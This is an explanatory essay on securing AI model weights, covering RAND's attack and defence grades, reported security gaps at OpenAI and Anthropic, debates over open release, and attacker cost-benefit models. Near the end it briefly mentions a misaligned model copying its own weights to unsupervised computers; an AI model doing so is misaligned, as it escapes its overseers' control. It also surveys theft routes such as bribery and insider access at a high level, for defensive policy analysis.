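# Does Model Weight Security Matter if the Strongest States Can Still Break It?

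## Model weights, who might steal them, and how well they are guarded

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. A developer produces them by training the model on a huge amount of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model and alter it. Several of the companies with the strongest models, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their weights secret and sell access to the model's outputs. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, which is called open release.

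Developers of closed models concede that they could not reliably stop a top intelligence service from stealing their weights. Some people conclude that guarding or withholding weights therefore achieves nothing (the impossibility argument). Others answer that even beatable security makes theft more expensive, slower and riskier, and puts it beyond the reach of most would-be thieves (the cost-raising argument). Both arguments depend on what a thief gains, who is able to steal weights, and how well the weights are guarded now.

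### What a copy is worth

Training a model costs far more than running the finished one. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation whose study of weight security supplies much of the vocabulary in this debate, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These prices date from 2023 and 2024, but the gap between the two costs explains why anyone would want to steal a model. A thief skips the training run, the data gathering and the research behind both, and pays only to run the model.

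To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The architecture is hard to protect because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might even work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights are a better thing to guard because few people need to read them in full and because they are large. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, has terabytes of weights. If a defender limits outgoing data to ten megabits a second, one terabyte takes a little over nine days to leave.

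A company that sells access to a model can screen requests with classifiers, which are smaller models that detect and block dangerous content. It can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, ban customers, or withdraw the model. These controls are on the company's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere. The copied model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but a holder, meaning any actor with a working copy, can retrain it to comply, and the developer cannot recall the file.

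Theft and open release are alike in this respect, and the RAND report accepts the corollary that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it. They differ in how many people get the model, since a thief may have every reason to keep the file private, whereas open release makes it available to everyone at once.

### The routes to the weights

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Six were national security officials specialising in information security, six came from the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security roles. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 routes by which an attacker could reach model weights, in nine categories.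 It included a route if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it emerging but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

Four of the categories cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's outputs. The other four are wiretaps and other ways into isolated networks; physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover; attacks through the supply chain of vendors and software; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and sending a spy to apply for a job.

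An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Not all the tools are exotic, either. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

The experts also scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for different grades of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to carry out that step against an average technology company with only basic defences. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every attacker up to the level of criminal syndicates, and higher for states. Those eight matter only to companies that want to keep out intelligence services, and RAND suspects that many companies have not thought about them.

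### Five grades of attack and five of defence

RAND grades attacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. It defines each security level by the operational capacity with the same number.

| Level | What RAND claims for the system | Operations in question | Who mounts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | "amateur attempts" (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
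| SL2 | "can likely thwart" | "most professional opportunistic efforts", of moderate effort or without a chosen target (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
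| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" | "most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

The OC levels classify operations, so one organisation can work at more than one level. A leading intelligence service runs more than a hundred standard OC4 operations a year, by RAND's definition, and reserves OC5 for its few highest-priority targets. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on both the state's capabilities and how badly it wants that developer's model.

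These definitions are all probabilistic. The words "likely" and "most" both allow for failures, and for SL5 RAND's authors use a weaker verb as well. The definitions also concern single operations, and RAND's authors note that many attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a system stops 95 per cent of the operations of some grade and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A state that keeps trying may therefore get into an SL4 system. An SL3 system may still stop some of a state's attempts, since its definition gives no assurance about OC4 operations but does not imply that they all succeed.

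The requirements become much stricter at each level and reduce productivity much more. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, the developer runs a programme against insider threats, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. SL5 requires eight layers and protection equivalent to that of top-secret government material. It also requires all copies of the weights, except those in production use, to stay on a network with no outside connection.

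In 2024 RAND wrote of its top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard practice, and it expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to do better. But RAND had also excluded from the SL5 benchmark any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The remaining obstacle was years of engineering and reorganisation, which is serious but does not make SL5 impossible in principle. RAND's finding is therefore not enough to support an argument that assumes SL5 cannot be achieved at all.

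### What the experts could not agree on

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, including states. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

They divided the same way over practical measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered limits on the rate of output an incredibly useful defence, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. Their feasibility scores were also similar for OC1 to OC3 but varied widely for OC4 and OC5, so the published scores for state attackers are averages of very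 different estimates.

RAND's researchers suspect that the scores understate the threat. Capable attackers probably have methods that outside experts do not know about, most state operations never come to light, and a state that has already paid for its tools can mount another attack cheaply. These are good reasons to lean towards the pessimists on OC5, but they do not establish that a top state will always get in. Well-informed people disagreed widely, and that view is at one end of the range.

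### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The most recent outside assessment became public on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Another account of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both below level 3.

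The difference between being "at" SL3 and "just below" it could matter a good deal. RAND put insiders and outside criminal groups together in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company slightly short of SL3 might therefore be strong against criminal groups and weak against its own staff, or the other way round, and the grade alone would not show which.

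Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade, but not the larger finding about states, because Anthropic itself excludes the strongest attackers from those it claims to stop.

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). When it first applied the standard in May 2025, the company called it "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". Its August 2026 risk report gives more detail. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security practitioners, the protections cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. Anthropic adds that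 no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for protecting against such attackers.

Part of this boundary dates from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks. According to the policy's change log, the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". As written, ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insider threats without that exception.

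The policy never excluded all states either. Under its earlier wording, state programmes that rely on broad, untargeted techniques were in scope. The policy excluded programmes that single out Anthropic with novel attack chains or a recruited insider, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic said it excluded these actors because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, a reason unrelated to whether it was feasible to stop them. The reasoning is plausible for a model whose main danger is helping amateurs towards a biological weapon, since a state with its own laboratories gains little from such help. It is much less plausible for a model that excels at hacking or AI research, which a state could use immediately.

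Anthropic's August report lists ten controls against the attackers it aims to stop, according to ai.rud.is. They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people before anyone touches the weights, physical security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. It expects protecting the weights to get harder because new computing sites come online with uneven security, attackers improve faster than defences mature, and each legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities that the company closes off makes stealing the weights more attractive.

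Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, gives some idea of how far away the higher security levels are. The company aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks, the core of RAND's SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its key workflows under what it calls extreme security practices and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Most of the work so far has gone into measuring how much these practices reduce productivity, with less attention to physical security.

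### Known thefts

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is good evidence that no criminal or activist has posted a leading company's weights online, since people would notice within hours. But intelligence services could have stolen weights without the public finding out. A state would have every reason to keep its use of a stolen model secret, and national security experts told RAND's team that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

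RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The two were a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both copies apparently came from people the developer had given access to, without a break-in.

Two incidents in 2026 also began with insiders or people close to the inside, but neither reached the weights. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model with restricted distribution, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of finding out. Because they could use the model but not copy it, they lost access when the key stopped working.

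In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

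## The argument that withholding weights is pointless because states will steal them

The best-known version of the argument that withholding weights is pointless because states will steal them comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of models that anyone could download, and Zuckerberg published an open letter defending the release. Bills in California and in Washington would have limited which models companies could release this way, and Time called the letter a deft political move as well as a manifesto.

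Zuckerberg devoted most of the letter to other arguments: that open models are safer because more people can inspect them, that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta had suffered from depending on Apple's platform and did not want to repeat that. He discussed theft only to answer the objection that publishing weights would give China the most powerful models.

### Zuckerberg's reply to the China objection

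Mark Zuckerberg wrote that closing the models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024) reprints his reasons: America's adversaries are "great at espionage", "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is ...", and most technology companies are "far from operating in a way that would make this more difficult". He predicted that if models were closed, the leading ones would belong to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He wanted the United States to build an open ecosystem instead, and its leading companies to work closely with the government and allies so that they gained a lasting head start in using the technology.

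Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, told Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This doesn't answer the argument. If China will get the model anyway, giving it away does no further harm, so Miotti needs some reason to think that China might not get it, or might get it later or with more difficulty.

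*The Illusion of Open Source AI*, which McKay published the day after Zuckerberg's letter, called the step from "adversaries might steal it" to "we should give it away" a non-sequitur. One of McKay's two specific objections was that the security of "most tech companies" is irrelevant, because only a handful can build frontier models and those few could be made secure. That was fair in 2024, but the reviews that became public in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's scale. Zuckerberg's claim about poor defences therefore holds, at least against states, for two of the companies that matter most.

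McKay also asked why China had not already stolen the leading closed models. He wrote that Chinese AI progress had not sped up drastically over the previous year and had mostly drawn on open models such as Llama. The lack of a visible jump is weak evidence that China had stolen nothing, since an intelligence service would hide its use of a stolen model. The reliance on Llama is a bigger problem for Zuckerberg's argument because, if McKay was right about it, Meta's releases were giving Chinese developers something that espionage had not.

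### Investors and open-source advocates

In March 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further than Zuckerberg and wrote on X that he assumed American AI companies were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code right now", Fortune (2024) reported. He said China could get in by "simply bribing the cleaning crew to stick USB dongles into laptops". Elon Musk agreed that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor" to steal OpenAI's intellectual property.

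Andreessen's stated conclusion was that the government must immediately nationalize OpenAI, though he later clarified that he did not want this. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, Andreessen mainly meant to show the folly of OpenAI's turn to closed development. The joke works because someone who believes that Chinese spies are downloading everything can call for either openness or tighter security.

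About a month earlier, Andreessen had offered the ease of theft as a direct reason for openness. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he said that hiding source code is a poor way to secure software, because code is easy to steal and a thief then has a complete index of its flaws. He thought it better to publish the code and build the program so that it stays secure when everyone can read it. This advice is sound for ordinary software but doesn't carry over to weights. A company hides weights to keep other people from running the model, rather than to keep attackers from finding flaws it could fix, and public inspection can't make a dangerous ability safe in the hands of someone who wants to use it.

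Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, endorsed Zuckerberg's passage soon after it appeared. As McKay quotes him, Thompson was almost certain that China could already access Silicon Valley's best technology, and he saw "little point in trying to undo that". He thought the United States should rely on faster innovation, which he believed requires more openness.

Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he recalled a White House official telling him that the government could restrict the mathematics behind AI as it had restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz said the Russians got the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism, so the secrecy "didn't do anything positive". This is all-or-nothing reasoning, because it ignores any delay the secrecy may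 have caused. In April his firm published a summary of another interview, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), in which it claimed that "keeping secrets was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Those are the firm's words, and it named no employee who had leaked anything.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an advocate of open-source AI, made a broader version of the argument a year before Zuckerberg. He was arguing against a proposal to license the development of powerful models. He called the whole attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective", partly because digital information is so easy to steal and copy. He expected people to get the weights through blackmail, bribery and trickery, or to spend about $100 million training their own model. Licensing, he argued, would leave powerful models with those who have enormous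 resources and those with "the moral disregard to steal them".

Howard counts far more people as able to steal a model than Zuckerberg does. This helps his conclusion, because the more people who can steal a model, the fewer new holders a release creates. But it also makes his claim about theft much harder to defend. There is good evidence that a top intelligence service could steal weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a company near RAND's security level 3 can probably stop most amateurs and many criminal groups.

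People who believe that states steal AI do not always call for openness. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted that warning in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website that calls for stricter chip export controls.

### The five premises

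Zuckerberg moved from the ease of theft to the futility of closed models in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A top state can steal the weights.
2. Because it can, it will.
3. It will do so soon, while the model is still worth having.
4. The theft will cost it nothing that matters.
5. That state is the only recipient worth worrying about.

Therefore, the argument concludes, open release adds no harm. Since it also brings benefits, the developer should publish.

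The argument fails if any one of its assumptions is false. If the state might fail to steal the weights, or chooses to use its best operations on other targets, withholding the weights sometimes keeps the model out of its hands. If the theft takes a year, withholding denies the state a year's use of the model. If the theft would use up a rare software flaw or expose an agent, a release lets the state save that asset for another target. And if criminals or terrorists could do serious harm with the model, a release gives it to people who could not have stolen it.

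People who make this argument mostly defend its claim that states can steal the weights. Zuckerberg's three reasons (good spies, small files and careless companies) establish at most that claim. If Andreessen and Thompson were right that China already had everything, that would also establish the claims about willingness and speed, at least for the models of 2024. Neither offered evidence, and Andreessen called his view an assumption. None of the three discussed what stealing the weights would cost a state.

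Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg did address recipients other than states. He wrote that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, could use AI to police "less sophisticated actors" if everyone had access to similar generations of models. This supports the fifth premise, but only if defenders can turn greater computing power into protection. Miotti disputed that they can in Time, pointing out that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people.

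Zuckerberg's passage was also narrower than many later uses of it. He was answering people who wanted to close models because of China, so he could reasonably leave other recipients of the weights for another part of the letter. It is a mistake to treat the passage as a complete case for publishing weights.

### Theft as the baseline

The argument rests on a correct and important principle, which is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would happen anyway. If a locksmith publishes instructions for opening a lock that every burglar can already open, it makes little sense to blame him for all the burglaries that follow. Likewise, if a rival state will get a model regardless, the developer should not count everything the state does with it as a harm of release. Proponents of the impossibility argument take theft as the baseline and claim that it is as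 bad as release.

A simple model shows how much difference this baseline can make. Suppose that an AI model is worth having for T months. Each month, a rival state with a copy does harm *s*, and everyone else who would download it does harm *e*. If the developer withholds the weights, the state steals them with probability *p* after a delay of *d* months. The theft uses resources that the state could have used to do harm *k* elsewhere.

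With release, total harm is (*s* + *e*)T. Without it, expected harm is *p*[*s*(T − *d*) − *k*]. The marginal harm of release is the difference between them:

*s*[(1 − *p*)T + *pd*] + *pk* + *e*T

This is zero if theft is certain (*p* = 1), immediate (*d* = 0) and free (*k* = 0), and if nobody else would do any harm (*e* = 0). These four conditions are the five premises, with "can" and "will" combined in *p*. If none of the harms is negative and the state's copy is dangerous, all four conditions must hold for the result to be zero.

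In an example with invented numbers, the model is useful for 12 months, the state would do 10 units of harm a month, and everyone else together would do 2. Theft is 80 per cent likely, takes 3 months and costs the state nothing. Release then leads to 144 units of harm, of which 120 come from the state. Withholding leads to an expected 0.8 × 10 × 9 = 72 units. The marginal harm of release is the difference, which is also 72 units.

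So if theft is highly probable and fairly quick, releasing the weights adds half as much harm as it would without theft. Ignoring theft would overstate the harm by a factor of two, which is a serious mistake. But treating the harm as zero because the state will probably get the model anyway is a mistake of exactly the same size.

The calculation assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate, ignores the costs of failed attempts, and counts only harm, so it can't yet show whether release is worthwhile. It also assumes that the state has no comparable model. If the state has a nearly equal one, *s* should include only the extra harm that the American model makes possible, which may be small. Having such a model makes release look less dangerous, but it also gives the state less reason to steal the American one.

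Another problem with treating theft as a fixed baseline is that the developer that decides whether to publish also decides how well to guard the weights, and better security lowers *p* and lengthens *d*. A company that neglects its security would have to show that better protection was impossible or not worth its cost before citing likely theft as a reason to publish.

### A more modest version

Defenders of open release can concede that it adds some harm and still argue that the benefits to startups, universities and allies are greater. This is the most charitable reading of Zuckerberg's letter, which compares a world where only a few companies and America's rivals have the best models with one where everyone has them.

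On this reading, the argument can work even if its premises are only partly true. Theft need only be likely enough, and quick enough, to bring the marginal harm of release below the benefit. In the example above, release would be justified if its benefits were worth more than 72 units, rather than the 144 required without the prospect of theft. That prospect can therefore change whether release is justified, and someone who already thought highly of open models could reasonably cite it as an additional reason to publish.

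Critics who ignore theft overstate the harms of releasing weights, but developers overstate the benefits if they compare release with a world in which startups and universities have no AI at all. A startup that cannot download a closed model can usually pay to use it, so it gains from release only what the weights offer beyond paid access. That may still be a lot. With the weights, a company can keep its data on its own machines, retrain the model for its own work, and keep using it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the product. For a university that studies how models work internally, paid access to the outputs may be almost useless.

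This version is strongest for a model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of a state that could steal it quickly. It is much weaker for a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths, because state theft does not reduce *e*. For a model with few dangerous abilities, theft hardly matters, because the case for publishing it is good even if nobody could steal it.

### The dispute of 2026

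The argument about open release intensified again in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than a hundred companies and other groups signed an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

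The signatories defended open weights on grounds other than theft. They wrote that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers more control over their data. They accepted that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Only one phrase in the letter comes close to the impossibility argument. The signatories wrote that closed models are not inherently safe because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They used this to argue against relying on a few suppliers, each a single point of failure. They did not claim that any state had stolen a model or inevitably would, and nearly all of the letter would still hold if closed models were perfectly secure.

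Amodei did not argue from weight theft either in his reply, which appeared on Anthropic's website within days. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He disagreed with the signatories about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, called his position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In that case, his support for harmless open models might soon not cover the best ones.

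When Amodei wrote in his statement that it is "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights", he was referring to models that authoritarian governments build for themselves. Out of context, the sentence is easy to misread as agreement that secrecy is useless. His point was that a Chinese model trained in secret for the army could be more dangerous than one that anybody can download. That has no bearing on whether an American company should publish the weights of its own models.

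Zuckerberg also did not use the theft argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words published on 10 August. In 2024 he had warned of a world in which a few big companies and foreign adversaries held the leading models. Two years later he argued almost entirely from the danger of concentrated power. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He thought the same would be true of cybersecurity and business. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others raise.

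Parts of the essay fit poorly with Zuckerberg's earlier claim that closing models will not work. He wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He credited export controls on chips with slowing foreign developers, and suggested that when new capabilities emerge the US government should perhaps have "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". The government can have such a period only if someone keeps the model from its rivals in the meantime. These views do not formally contradict each other, since Zuckerberg could believe that companies will keep their weights secure for two months and then lose them. But it is hard to value short leads so highly and also think that delaying theft is worthless.

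Meta's conduct has also been mixed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about which models it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). Over the following year Meta released some models openly and kept others proprietary (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). On the day of the essay it published Muse Glimmer, a set of laptop-sized models trained on the outputs of the larger and still proprietary Muse Spark. It also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta may have kept models closed for purely commercial reasons, so this doesn't refute the 2024 argument. It does suggest that the company saw some value in withholding weights, even if it believed Chinese spies could steal them.

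By 2026, people who called withholding weights pointless more often cited open competitors than theft by states. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that developers had made more than 200,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The article concludes that if American companies stopped publishing weights, they would probably not slow China down, and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead.

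This argument also depends on a baseline, but the evidence for that baseline is much better, because anyone can count downloads and test the models. The argument doesn't require successful spying, and it covers criminals and terrorists as well as states, since they can download the Chinese models too. But it applies only to abilities that open models already have or will soon have. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. During those months, the existence of open competitors is no reason to think that a rival already has the frontier model, and a state that wants the weights still has to steal them.

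## The attacker's calculation

Almost no security measure is unbeatable, so engineers have long judged measures by how much it costs to beat them. The cost-raising argument applies the same test to the security of model weights. It works only if higher costs deter some thieves or make those who try succeed less often.

### The work factor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) adopts a principle from analysts of physical security, which is to compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. This cost is usually called the work factor.

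Their example was a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds, without stopping, would need 26 days to try them all. A computer that tests a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. The password may be good enough against the typist, but it is a minor barrier to a military or industrial spy with a large computer. It makes little sense to call it secure or insecure without saying against whom. RAND likewise defined each security level by the attackers it can probably stop.

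Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle fits computers imperfectly. A defender can calculate how long guessing takes, but systematic guessing is hopeless against many mechanisms. The attacker must instead wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. The same is mostly true of stealing model weights. No thief will guess a modern encryption key, so he looks for a carelessly stored copy of the key or a flaw in the software that uses it, and no formula predicts how much work it takes to find one. A cap on outgoing data is one of the few exceptions. As long as it holds, even a very skilled thief needs a predictable number of days to copy the weights out.

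The same paper discusses a cheaper kind of protection, which records a theft without preventing it. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep anyone out, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. This helps if the stolen file is a battle plan, because the general can draw up another. Replacing stolen weights doesn't help in the same way, because the stolen copy works just as well as before. Detection still matters if it exposes the thief, but Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could guarantee detection, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records.

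### When theft pays

A thief also cares about how much the weights are worth and what happens if he is caught. A simple rule combines these. It pays to attack when

*pV* > *c* + *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds and *V* is what the weights are worth to the thief. The marginal cost *c* is what this one operation costs him, *q* is the chance that someone detects it and traces it to him, and *L* is what he loses if that happens. For a state, *L* might include diplomatic damage and sanctions.

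*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses a simpler version of the calculation for criminals who want money. Their average gain across all attempts, including those that fail, must exceed their costs. These costs include finding a victim, breaking in, and turning access into cash.

The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

| Case | *p* | *V* | *c* | *q* | *L* | Expected gain (*pV*) | Expected cost (*c* + *qL*) | Does theft pay? |
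|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 0.6 | 500 | 5 | 0.1 | 200 | 300 | 25 | Yes |
| Hardened security | 0.2 | 500 | 60 | 0.3 | 200 | 100 | 120 | No |
| Hardened security, state that wants the weights badly | 0.2 | 5,000 | 60 | 0.3 | 200 | 1,000 | 120 | Yes |

One attempt in five on the hardened system still succeeds, but the thief who values the weights at 500 now does better to stay away. Deterring him took all three improvements, because any two would have left theft profitable. For example, if the developer had only cut the chance of success to 0.2 and raised the cost to 60, the expected gain of 100 would still have exceeded the expected cost of 80.

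A thief breaks even if the value of the weights equals the expected cost of the attack divided by its chance of success. Hardening raises this break-even value from about 42 to 600. It therefore deters everyone who values the weights between those figures, but nobody who values them at more than 600. How much this achieves depends on how many potential thieves are in that range and how dangerous they are.

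The state in the last row attacks anyway. To deter it, the developer would have to cut its chance of success below 2.4 per cent with its costs unchanged, or raise its costs from 120 to more than 1,000 with its chance of success unchanged. Neither looks easy, and deterrence is probably the wrong goal against such a state.

Security can be useful even if it doesn't deter the attacker. Under the stronger security, the state's first attempt fails 80 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent. If it keeps trying, and each attempt is independent, it needs five operations on average to get one copy. Its expected cost per copy, including the costs of exposure, rises from 42 to 600. The impossibility argument is right that the state will probably get the weights in the end if nothing else changes, but it doesn't follow that the defences made no difference.

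The rule leaves out risk aversion, which could lead a government to pass up an operation with a positive expected value. It also depends on what the thief believes, so a developer that looks well defended may deter some attacks that would have worked. A thief may also skip a worthwhile operation because the same team could be doing something more valuable. For an organisation with limited staff, *c* should therefore include the value of the best operation it gives up.

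### What stolen weights are worth

The value *V* varies enormously between thieves. Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through the possible motives. Banerjee describes the list as hasty, and its numbers are guesses, but it is useful because several of the obvious motives turn out to be weak.

The most obvious use of stolen weights is to sell access to the model, as its developer does. Banerjee thinks this would lose money, because a country like Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, the developer could release it too and undercut the thief. Selling access would also expose the thief, because the developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on the suspicious service.

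A thief could instead sell the file to another government, and Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more. He assumes that the only buyers would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI, and he is not sure that stolen weights have much financial value, partly because open models may be only a few months behind. A buyer should pay only for the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. If the stolen model is about six months ahead, that difference could be large on the day of the theft and close to nothing a year later.

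Weights also reveal little about the developer's methods beyond the architecture, so they are of limited help in building the next model. Banerjee mentions an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief might get the secrets out by asking the model. He also points out that someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets along the way. Those secrets make the theft worth more, but the developer could lose them even if the weights stayed safe.

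The strongest motives are to use the model for something its developer would not allow, and to get it before anyone else. A thief could use a retrained copy for mass surveillance or weapons development. If the developer uses an unreleased model internally that greatly speeds up AI research, a rival country could use a stolen copy to speed up its own. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes research five times faster, and he thinks stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a country that is behind to overtake the leader. Such a model could be worth many times the price of any training run. This implies that a developer should guard its unreleased models most carefully, even though they earn nothing directly.

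Two other possibilities don't fit a calculation about money. Activists might steal a model and publish it because they believe AI should be open. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might copy its own weights to computers where nobody supervises it. Banerjee lists both possibilities, and considers it unlikely that a state would publish stolen weights, because publishing them would reveal the theft.

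If a government could train a comparable model itself, a stolen one is worth at most the chips, data, research and time it saves. This limit does not apply to a government that could not train one however much it spent, but such a government may also lack the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. *V* is most likely to be very high for a country with plenty of chips and a serious AI programme that is somewhat behind.

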